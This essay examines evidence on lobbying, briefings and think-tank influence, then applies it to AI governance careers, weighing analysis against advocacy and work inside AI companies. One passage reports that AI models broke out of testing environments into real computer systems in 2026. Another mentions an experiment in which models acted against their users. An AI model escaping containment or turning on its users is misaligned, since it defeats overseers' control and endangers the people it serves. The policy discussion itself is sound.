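The campaign for cheap AIDS drugs in Africa shows how outside influence can work. ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists, and other citizens' groups wanted manufacturers to be allowed to make generic versions without paying the patent holders. The drug industry, which had more resources, opposed them, and Congress dropped the plan from a trade bill. President Clinton then introduced it by executive order. Such victories do not always last. Clinton's Interior Department restricted mine-processing sites in 1997, but President Bush's appointees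 rescinded the policy after he took office in 2001.

Few people who take a government job will set an administration's position, but sides with more allies among committee chairs and department-level officials did better on most measures of success.

Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015), in *Partners in Advocacy*, cite figures from the same project showing that the side with more high-level officials won 78% of the time, whereas the side with more campaign donations won 50%. The 2008 manuscript of the book had reported no systematic link between success and high-level allies, so the result seems to depend on how it is calculated.

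The 78% also overstates the officials' effect. Mahoney and Baumgartner argue that officials have time to lead on only a few issues and pick the ones they expect to win. They look for a side that already has money, active groups and other prominent officials behind it. Some of them therefore joined sides that were already likely to win, and outsiders had done much to make those sides attractive.

People inside and outside government often work on the same campaign. Baumgartner and colleagues identified 2,221 leading advocates, about 40% of whom worked in government, and many of these lobbied other officials.

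### Experiments in two state legislatures

Comparisons between issues cannot prove that lobbying caused a result. Field experiments can provide stronger evidence of causation because researchers randomly choose who receives a message.

Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018) tested briefings from inside a legislature. In 2015 a staffer for the bipartisan veterans' caucus in a southern state's legislature briefed 76 members of the lower house, nearly all in person. The staffer briefed each member on four bills, which Zelizer had picked at random from a list of 16, explaining what each bill would do and cost and saying that the caucus had not endorsed it.

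Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they had received a briefing and 8.1% of the bills on which they had not. The 304 bill briefings therefore produced about 16 extra cosponsorships. Only one of the bills received any opposing floor votes, so the experiment cannot show whether the briefings changed a law.

That bill had a serious drafting error when the briefings took place. Legislators who had heard about it from the staffer were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single bill, but it suggests that the briefings did more than remind legislators that the bills existed.

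The staffer was Zelizer himself, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He was then a doctoral student working in someone else's office, so his position was closer to a placed fellow's than a career official's. His result is encouraging for newcomers because he had good information and access to the building but no seniority.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four further experiments that tested whether outsiders could do the same. In the southern state, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed some members face to face, while the caucus staffer gave others the same information. In a north-eastern state, a private college's lobbyist sent legislators research on two education programmes in two successive years. The president of a colleges' trade association later did something similar.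 The lobbyist and the president both asked legislators to tweet their support.

| Experiment | Who supplied the information | Sign of support | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2015 | Caucus staffer | Cosponsoring | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | Caucus staffer | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | Citizen advocate | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
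| Education funding, 2016 | College lobbyist | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Education funding, 2017 | College lobbyist | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Student aid, 2018 | Trade association president | Tweet | 0% | 0% |

None of the outsiders had a detectable effect, and hearing from the college lobbyist in both years made no difference either. Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates.

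The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. By chance, the staffer's 2016 briefings covered two already popular bills disproportionately often. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the staffer's estimated effect fell from over 10 points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. The comparison is also between two individuals, and the staffer, apparently Zelizer again, may have been better at explaining bills than the advocate.

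These experiments also don't show that lobbying is useless. The lobbyists approached legislators after the bills' main contents were settled, and they may have more influence while the text is still open. The experiments in the north-eastern state left out party leaders, so they did not measure the effect of lobbying them. The first excluded leaders because the college's lobbyist, who presumably thought they mattered most, insisted on contacting them whatever the lottery decided.

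Other experiments have had mixed results. Camp and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group did not make legislators more likely to support its bill, although calls from constituents may have. In a 2022 study by Grose and others, lobbying legislators' aides raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when it took place over dinner, not in the capitol building. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement*, call the effect of lobbying on policy contested and cite several studies that find one.

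Persuading one legislator can also win over others. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) reports that legislators often take their positions from colleagues. Someone with time for only a few meetings may therefore do best to meet with legislators whom others trust on the subject.

### Briefings for Brazilian mayors and trials in American cities

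Legislators have to win over colleagues to change policy, whereas a mayor can often do it by giving an instruction. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment, run with Brazil's national association of municipalities, on whether mayors act on research. From 1,818 mayors coming to a convention in Brasília, the researchers invited a random 881 to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment, and gave the mayors a printed summary.

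The researchers contacted the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% were using reminder letters, and attending the 45-minute session raised the probability of using them by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so each invitation raised the probability by about 4 points on average.

In a separate experiment by Hjort and colleagues, 764 municipal officials gave up lottery tickets worth roughly $36 on average to learn the results of a trial of an early childhood programme. They were willing to pay more for the results of larger studies, and those results changed their estimates of the programme's effect more. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

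A short meeting changed what some local governments did within two years. The reminder letters they adopted are cheap and simple, which probably helped. Some mayors may also have adopted them because the session drew their attention to the idea, regardless of the evidence.

Evidence had much less influence in American cities. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to official letters and messages. The cities had helped design the trials and agreed to the changes beforehand, so they had few obvious reasons to ignore the results. DellaVigna and colleagues went back to the 67 departments involved and found that the cities had adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases.

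Cities were not much more likely to adopt a change if it had worked. According to Collins, in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, they adopted 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that appeared to make things worse. They adopted changes with large effects somewhat more often, but the difference could be due to chance.

The best predictor of whether a city kept using a letter or message after a trial was whether it had already been sending a version of it before the trial. Cities were less likely to keep communications created for the trial. Cost does not seem to be the reason, because the pattern was the same for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to organisational inertia. The experts and practitioners whose predictions they collected had expected good evidence to matter more than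 it did.

### Why a briefing works in one place and fails in another

The briefings that worked reached people who could act on them easily and on their own. A Brazilian mayor could order a tax letter, and a state legislator could cosponsor a bill by signing it. In the American cities, somebody had to add a new message to the department's yearly routine and keep it there, and the person who liked the result may not have been the one who ran the mailing.

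Trust probably mattered as well. The Brazilian mayors heard from an association that represents them, and Zelizer's legislators heard from a caucus that had taken no position. The college's lobbyist, in contrast, asked for money for the college on a page with the college's logo at the top, so the legislators being lobbied had good reason to discount the message.

The result for the veterans' advocate is harder to explain. He had strong relationships in the legislature, gave his briefings in person and covered the same facts as the staffer. Legislators may have assumed that he would support almost any bill for veterans, and so learned little from his support about whether a particular bill was any good.

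Competition for attention could explain one of the other failures. When the trade association's president emailed legislators about student aid in 2018, dozens of colleges were meeting with them about the same subject, so one more message could hardly have added much.

This is partly guesswork, because the experiments differed in country, subject and measure of success. Only the 2016 experiment on veterans' bills changed the messenger while keeping the information the same, and it was too small to settle whether the messenger matters.

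### Whose research governments use

In the United States, think tanks often produce the research that goes into a briefing. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced the citations among about 2 million policy documents dated 1998 to 2021 from more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies.

When government bodies cited work that drew on scientific papers, they most often cited think tanks, ahead of other government bodies and international organisations, but work they cited with no scientific references came mostly from other parts of government. This difference was especially strong in Congress.

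This is good evidence that officials use outside research, but much weaker evidence that the research changes their minds. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did, so some committees were probably looking for support for what they already wanted to do.

A think tank's influence therefore depends partly on elections. If the pattern holds, committees will be more receptive to left-leaning think tanks from January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. Right-leaning ones will probably lose influence, particularly in the House. A researcher choosing an employer for the next two years has reason to consider this, just as someone applying for a political job would.

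Research that cites scientific papers seems to cross party lines somewhat more easily. When they use science, left- and right-leaning think tanks still seldom cite each other, but both make more use of non-ideological institutions such as RAND. Kim and colleagues also found that think tanks with more scientific references in their reports received more citations from other think tanks. They cannot tell whether the science caused either result, because less divisive subjects may attract more scientific work.

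Citations also don't capture influence through private briefings or through researchers who take government jobs and bring their ideas with them, as Saif Khan did before the chip export controls. The comparison of sources leaves out universities and companies, so think tanks' lead over other outsiders may be smaller than it looks.

### What contacts and staff are worth

Many people take a government job partly for the contacts it will give them later. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen measured the value of these contacts by studying lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been powerful.

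The senator's departure did not change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so clients had evidently been paying for access. This does not show that the access got them the policies they wanted. In the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, organisations that employed more former officials were very slightly more successful on two of four measures.

The lobbyists lost about a quarter of their revenue when the senator left. Someone who plans to spend two years in Congress and then work from outside would run a similar risk by relying on one patron. But the lobbyists kept the other three-quarters, which suggests that clients also valued their expertise and other contacts. Those last longer than a tie to one senator, and people can acquire some of them outside government.

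Staff influence on members of Congress is harder to measure. The political scientists Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan found in 2017 that House members who had employed the same senior aide, one after the other, were more alike in their voting and legislative effectiveness than one would otherwise expect. The aides may have brought their methods with them or chosen similar bosses.

Zelizer's 2015 experiment is better evidence that staff can change what legislators do, because he randomized the briefings. But it took place in one state and concerned bills that few people wanted to oppose. Together, these studies make it likely that ordinary staff have some influence of their own, though far less than an administration has when it takes a side.

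### What carries over to AI

None of these studies is about AI, which is a newer policy area than most of those they cover. Baumgartner and colleagues found that nearly all the disputes in their sample concerned existing policies, which already reflected the outcome of earlier fights. AI has fewer established programmes and fewer officials whose careers depend on them, which is a reason to expect policy to change on more than 31% of AI issues within two years. But companies that benefit from the absence of rules will defend it. For a new AI proposal, 31% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of success over that period. The estimate should be higher if the administration supports the proposal and much lower if it does not.

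The rapid growth in public attention to AI should change the estimate less than many campaigners hope. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much attention an issue received and whether policy changed. Policy did change significantly on four of the seven most prominent issues, but three of those four were major presidential initiatives. Attention also attracts opponents. Mahoney and Baumgartner expect officials to avoid leading on issues with very heavy news coverage or extreme partisan conflict, and AI could become such an issue before the next presidential election.

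Because AI is technical, officials need more help with it than with less technical subjects. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues sent questionnaires to 12 decision-makers in North America and Europe, including a senator. On AI, the senator wrote, "We are not prepared, in any way." He also wrote that he could not consider all the important details of an issue without interest groups. He checks their claims and asks who disagrees with them, and if he later learns of a major objection they left out, he discounts what they told him.

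One senator's answers are anecdotal, but they fit the experiments. Legislators who know little about a subject have more to learn from a briefing but are less able to tell whether it is accurate, so they have to judge the person giving it. This favours staff and researchers with no obvious stake in the result, and outsiders who volunteer the best arguments against their own proposal. An AI company's lobbyist may persuade fewer people than they do, even if the lobbyist knows more than any of them.

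The kind of proposal matters too. The mayors adopted only a letter, and no experiment has tested whether a briefing can get a government to adopt something as expensive or disputed as a licensing system for AI models. The American cities' experience suggests that officials change existing practices more readily than they start new ones. An extra test in CAISI's existing agreements with companies, or a clause in the annual defence bill, would probably take effect sooner than a new agency, even if the evidence for the agency were better.

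## With little time left, should outside work be analysis or advocacy?

People outside government can do analysis, which means working out what a law should say, or advocacy, which means persuading officials to adopt it. Many jobs mix the two, but think tanks mostly pay for analysis and campaign groups for advocacy. In the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Jason Green-Lowe (2025) argues that people who worry about advanced AI put far too much of their effort into analysis. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws, and wrote the series partly to raise money for it, so he had a direct interest in the conclusion.

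### The argument for more advocacy

Green-Lowe observes that good policy ideas don't spread by themselves. He estimates that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Somebody has to use those minutes to explain the idea, then find a member of Congress to sponsor it and answer the companies that object.

Green-Lowe then argues that the main obstacle is AI companies' incentives, which better knowledge will not change. A company that releases a model early keeps the profit and market share, while the public suffers most of any serious harm the model does. Car makers once left out seat belts for similar reasons. He thinks existing research already supports some basic rules, such as making developers get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before they release a billion-dollar model.

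He then argues that governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so a researcher is worth adding when there are many advocates but not when there are only a few.

A simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose the field's impact is proportional to the number of advocates multiplied by the number of researchers. This is generous to research, since doubling the researchers would double what every advocate achieves. Even so, a field of fixed size would achieve most with equal numbers of each, so one with three researchers per advocate would achieve more by moving some researchers into advocacy. But this calculation assumes research matters only through advocates, when officials also read it directly and some researchers take their ideas into government.

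Finally, Green-Lowe argues against delay. Industry will oppose a safety bill whenever somebody introduces it, so waiting won't reduce the opposition, and people learn to lobby mainly by doing it. In May 2025 he estimated that a bill that already had massive support could lead to working regulations by October 2027, but that a campaign that first had to build that support would take until about 2030.

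For someone starting in December 2026, the same estimates give May 2029 in the faster case and 2031 or later in the slower one. Both dates are too late for anyone who expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027. On the shortest timelines, his reasoning therefore favours lobbying on decisions that need no new legislation, such as executive orders and testing agreements, more than building a mass movement.

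### How he counted researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe sorted the staff of US AI governance organisations by job title, using the organisations' public websites and, to a lesser extent, LinkedIn. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications and engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did, and counted some people as half-time. This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate, which he rounds to three.

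Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, gives the same figure, but Segerie took it from Green-Lowe and did not do a new count. The figure therefore does not reflect changes in the field since Green-Lowe's count, including any hiring by the new AI campaign groups for the midterms.

Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates also depends on whom he excluded. He left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Adding the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group he also excluded, would raise it to 4.0. He did not publish his list of names, so others can't easily check his decisions. Still, he would have to be badly wrong for advocates to outnumber researchers. Even when he assumed that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, the ratio was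 almost three to one.

For comparison, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, more than five for every advocate in his count. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance on AI safety, because most of those lobbyists would be employed even if AI safety were not an issue, working on matters such as copyright and privacy.

### How many policymakers take the risk seriously?

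Segerie wants at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials about AI risks, and warns readers that he has "skin in this game". He bases his view on his impression, from two years of meetings, that most senior policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

Segerie describes four stages of belief. At Level 0, policymakers know that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1, they are convinced that AI threatens human survival. At Level 2, they actively work to reduce that threat, and at Level 3, they do so even if it harms them somewhat politically or they have no allies. Segerie says that in his median meeting with a senior policymaker, the policymaker starts below Level 0.

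He reports that 40 sitting members of Congress, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A week later he gave the number as 39 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats). He rates these public discussions at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at Level 3.

Segerie also says the number has doubled about every 5.5 months, from a handful in early 2023. That rate cannot be right for the whole period, because it would mean seven doublings by mid-2026, and even growth from a single member to 40 takes just over five. The number has risen, but forecasts based on this rate would be too optimistic.

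Another survey, *What Washington Says About AGI*, found only about 20 members of Congress who take AGI seriously. One AI model searched for every member's public statements and another scored them, and the researcher admits that the results are noisy. Interest in AGI did not follow party lines. But a member who talks about AGI may want companies to build it faster. Two Republicans on the list, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, were concerned about losing a race with China.

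A few members have gone much further. In September 2026, after Segerie's count, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban.

Policymakers may respond quickly once somebody tells them about the danger of AI. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, testified about it to a House committee. Afterwards Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, records that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked at a gathering of lawmakers in April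 2026 whether the AI race might end in "our own destruction". One speaker there told the lawmakers that he didn't think AI would kill them. Being frightened at a hearing does not commit a lawmaker to a bill, and an expert who disagrees may well reduce that fear.

Segerie does not expect a single meeting to achieve much. He cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective kinds of persuasion studied, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message several times from independent people. This is a reasonable argument for several groups doing similar work, although the experiments on state legislators found no benefit from a second year of a college lobbyist's messages.

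### What ControlAI's briefings achieved

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has tested mass briefings on a larger scale than most groups. It asks each politician for a meeting, explains that AI could cause human extinction, and invites them to support its statement in public. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, thinks most politicians have never heard of the danger. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) criticises think tanks for assuming that politicians know about it and need persuading, and argues that this assumption makes the think tanks worry too much about seeming respectable.

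Between December 2024 and January 2026, ControlAI briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and won the support of over 110 British ones, according to Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026). By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. The briefing totals include other countries, so dividing the number of British supporters by them would not give a success rate.

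lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, give a proper rate. About 48.5% of British politicians who had not already supported the campaign did so after a meeting. By May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had done most of this work in 16 months, starting with no contacts in Parliament. The two writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

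They also compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. Only two recruited politicians as fast, and both had more money or better connections. But the writers chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so the comparison cannot show how often such efforts fail. The 48.5% covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the message than the rest.

Signing the statement carries some political risk, but perhaps less than claimed. The statement mentions extinction and says superintelligence would endanger national security, which few politicians had said before. But its request is milder. It calls on the British government to keep its existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing party policy.

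Some supporters have since acted in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order a data centre or AI model to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it by May. After 16 months, three people had got the subject debated in Parliament and helped write an amendment that could become law. This is faster than most lobbying campaigns researchers have studied, though none of it binds a company yet.

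### Could early rules lock in mistakes?

Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, worries that advocates could succeed too soon. Although he told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, he thinks nobody yet understands the problem well enough to write lasting rules. He also warns that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices limit later ones. For example, he thinks open-source AI may help to stop a few companies from gaining too much power, but a rule written around today's companies could discourage it.

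Green-Lowe answers that lawmakers can plan for change. CAIP's draft law would have created an office to update its technical thresholds, and he thinks even a law that became obsolete in a few years would protect people until then. The evidence is mixed. Colorado replaced its broad AI law before that law took effect, which suggests that states can undo mistakes, but federal officials took a year to close the loophole in the chip export rules.

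Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. Ball considers it unlikely that an AI system would turn against people, so for him a bad law could easily do more harm than a late one. Segerie thinks that if the chance of an AI takeover is close to 50%, the risk of doing nothing is much greater than the risk of a clumsy rule. He cites Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who puts that chance at about 45% if governments do little more than they do now, and about 19% under a strong, well-enforced international agreement. Greenblatt had earlier put the second figure at 7%, which shows how uncertain such estimates are. Someone who shares Ball's view has good reason to prefer analysis for now, while someone who shares Greenblatt's should accept more risk of error.

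Short timelines both weaken and strengthen this objection. A badly designed law has less time to do damage before transformative AI arrives, but officials also have less time to correct it, and it would be in force when it mattered most. Advocates can reduce the risk by asking for measures that are easy to reverse, such as independent tests or a law with an expiry date.

### Alarm without a request

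Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has a harsher criticism of activists. He uses "pessimization" to describe a group dedicated to a goal bringing about the opposite of that goal. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* summarises his examples, which include AI safety. Its supporters warned that powerful AI would be dangerous, but several of the companies now racing to build it came out of their community. People heard that AI would be enormously important and missed the warning about danger.

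Segerie partly accepts this. He concludes that alarm backfires when it comes without a concrete proposal, because frightened people look for something to do and may start a rival laboratory. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* makes a related complaint, that people who want to slow AI down cannot explain how doing so would lead to better decisions. A lawmaker who leaves a briefing scared, with no bill to support, might well conclude that America must build superintelligence before China does.

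*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that Ngo compares real movements with an imaginary one that never makes mistakes. It argues that without the early AI safety advocates, the people discussing advanced AI would mostly have been optimists who barely noticed the risks. In a comment on the reply, Ngo agrees that the idea could demoralise people and that they should not decide what to do based on it alone. Neither can show what would have happened without the warnings, so the historical argument is less useful than the practical advice that advocates should know exactly what to ask for before a meeting.

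The opposite mistake is to make a request without explaining the danger. Segerie reports that about ten civil society groups left specific risks out of a joint submission to an international consultation because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign it. Segerie argues that officials who never understood the reason for a recommendation will drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. He also now thinks CeSIA was wrong to have removed the page about AI risks from its own website to look more respectable.

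### Would more advocacy make AI a party issue?

Advocates can also turn one party against their cause. Biden's executive order on AI, which needed no Republican votes, lasted only until Trump took office. Green-Lowe advises advocates to support only bills with sponsors from both parties and to hire people from both. He thinks a few hours of training can stop well-meaning staff from making comparisons that annoy conservatives, such as those to global warming.

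AI would have become a campaign issue even if safety groups had stayed quiet. In March 2026 a former Trump aide started a $100 million campaign for the president's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Concern about safety has been bipartisan so far. The members of Congress in Segerie's count were split almost evenly between the parties, and lawmakers from both parties were proposing safety measures in September 2026 after several cyber incidents (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

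This could change in January, when Democrats take over Congress. An advocate who works only with them could get a bill through both chambers faster, but Trump could then veto it.

### Somebody has to finish the proposals

Advocates can only promote proposals that exist, and Green-Lowe's own series partly supports the case for analysis. One of his posts lists "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody has worked out in detail and no campaigner has adopted. He blames this on too little advocacy. But these ideas also need analysts to decide whom the law covers, who enforces it, and what happens to a company that refuses to comply.

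He mainly criticizes abstract research. He observes that most of the field's work tries to predict the future or compare broad types of policy, rather than commenting on a particular law or regulation. A think tank researcher who drafts the definitions for a bill on model testing produces something a staffer can use that week. A 50-page paper on whether licensing is better than liability may be just as good, but somebody else must turn it into a bill, and a person who expects transformative AI in two years cannot assume that will happen.

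Segerie also wants some research to continue. He cites one experiment in all his presentations because it convinces policymakers better than argument does. The experiment showed that advanced AI models may act against their users. He would also fund research into which explanations change officials' minds, since advocates mostly have to guess.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP shows how quickly an outside group can lose what it has built. In two years, its staff of about ten held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers from both parties. Its eight briefings reached over 150 staffers. In three cases congressional offices accepted CAIP's changes to draft bills, and one of these changes gave a proposed safety office more power. CAIP also wrote its own bill, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to have a licence and independent tests.

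CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety work, had supported it more than once, but most other such donors refused. CAIP was partly at fault because it hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members early after disagreements about direction. Segerie thought its strategy was sound and doesn't know why donors turned it down.

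Other advocacy groups have the same problem even if they are better run. Donors worry that lobbying may do harm, whereas a weak research paper usually just wastes money. American donors also get no tax deduction for gifts to groups whose main work is lobbying, and many foundations cannot fund them. A former CAIP employee guesses that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, with a range of 1% to 15%.

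The timing of CAIP's closure was especially unfortunate because the group had planned for a crisis. It wanted to have a bill written and the trust of congressional staffers by the time Congress was ready to act. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and officials began looking for proposals, CAIP no longer existed. Its former staff still had their knowledge and some of their contacts, but they were no longer paid to use them.

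More money is available now. Anthropic's $40 million for the Public First network would have kept CAIP going for many years, but that money went to elections. A group that relies on one AI company may also find it hard to ask for rules the company dislikes. Anyone considering an advocacy job has reason to check how long the group's funding will last and who provides it, since a two-year plan can't be completed if the money runs out after nine months.

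### One year and three years

In one year, an analyst can finish a draft bill or a testing method and give it to an office already working on the subject. This requires some knowledge of the law and a contact in that office, which a newcomer may spend much of the year acquiring. Analysis that starts from a general question will rarely affect a decision in that time.

An advocate can reach a lot of people in a year. ControlAI's only employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. An advocate can also help stop a bad proposal or join a campaign that is close to success, but a new campaign is unlikely to produce a federal law within a year.

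Over three years, analysis has a better chance of becoming policy. The chip export controls came two and a half years after Saif Khan's paper, although by then he worked in the White House. Advocates can hope for a state law, which took almost 20 months in California, or perhaps a federal one if Congress is already interested. They also have time to build the trust that CAIP was building when its money ran out.

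Someone with only a year should probably work on a decision that officials have already begun to consider, either by drafting text or by lobbying. In early 2027 the obvious choice is the AI safety bill that Democrats are expected to write. An analyst can help its drafters with the exact wording they will need within weeks. The bill will also need Republican votes to survive a veto, and an advocate whom Republicans trust can help win them.

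## What can policy staff at AI companies do that others cannot?

A policy manager at an AI developer can propose stricter model testing directly to the people who run the company, while campaigners who want the same change have to win over a legislature or an agency. If the company's leaders agree, the stricter testing can begin within weeks, because a private company needs no committee vote or public consultation to change how it works.

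Policy staff at AI companies do two jobs. One is to help write the company's own rules, such as which dangerous abilities it tests for, what safeguards a model needs before release, and which employees may use a model before the public can. The other is to represent the company to governments, which involves commenting on bills, briefing officials on new models, arranging government testing, and telling executives what a legislature is likely to do. Large companies tend to give the two jobs to separate teams, so someone who joins to improve the safety rules may have little contact with governments.

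Most of these employees cannot make a rule themselves, since executives approve it. Like congressional staff, they advise the person who decides.

### Why very short timelines favour company rules

AI companies use their most capable models internally before selling them. If an AI system replaces human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues predict, it will do so first inside a company, under whatever rules that company has set. Governments may not know the system exists. Someone who can change those rules in early 2027 could affect how the company tests the system, who can copy it, and how much it does without supervision. A federal bill introduced at the same time would still need votes, a signature and probably detailed regulations.

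The argument is strongest for timelines of one or two years. Over five years, legislatures have time to pass laws, which bind even companies whose managers dislike them. A company's own rule binds only that company, and its managers can drop it when it becomes expensive.

Company rules sometimes change how a developer handles a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter security and stronger filters than its earlier models had. No American law required these measures, but Anthropic's own policy did, because the company could no longer rule out the model helping someone make a biological weapon.

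In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. By early September the two companies had taken steps to pause training, partly in response, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. But on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The pauses came sooner than a law could have, but they did not stop work on stronger models.

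It is also unclear how much policy staff had to do with them. The letter's signatories included senior researchers, whom the companies would struggle to replace. A policy team acting alone has much less leverage.

### From one company's policy to state law

A company rule can have a wider effect if other companies copy it and legislators then make it compulsory. This has happened with the *safety framework*, a document in which a developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic borrowed graded levels for its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for models that could do more harm.

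| Date | Step | Months since Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks | 8 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish theirs as the Seoul deadline arrives | 17 |
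| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice includes frameworks for the most powerful models | 22 |
| September 2025 | California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework | 24 |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | 28 |

Others helped Anthropic start this process. Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with key ideas behind its policy. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and it co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul, which produced the promises. Governments did much to spread the idea, but they could point to a document that a leading developer had already adopted.

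EU and US state laws differ in what they require developers to publish. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and signing the code of practice is one way to show that they do. Developers that sign must give their full framework to the European Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce a risk. California requires developers to publish their frameworks, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* notes that New York's RAISE Act does too from January 2027.

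California's law, SB 53, also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A sentence that a company employee writes into the framework can therefore become legally enforceable without a legislator voting on it. An outside analyst can suggest the sentence, and a legislative aide can draft the law that gives it force, but neither can put it in the framework.

This is the best evidence that work inside a company can affect the whole industry, but legislators might have thought of requiring written safety protocols without Anthropic. Scott Wiener published the outline of his first California bill in the same month that Anthropic published its policy, and the full bill of February 2024 already required such a protocol. Anthropic's example probably mattered more later, because developers could hardly call a duty unworkable if they were already carrying it out.

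Basing a law on what companies already do can also keep it weak. Negotiations over SB 53 removed independent audits, the requirement that went furthest beyond existing practice. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that developers might otherwise cut back their safety programmes to compete. That is a good public reason for the law, but it also suited a company that had already paid for such a programme.

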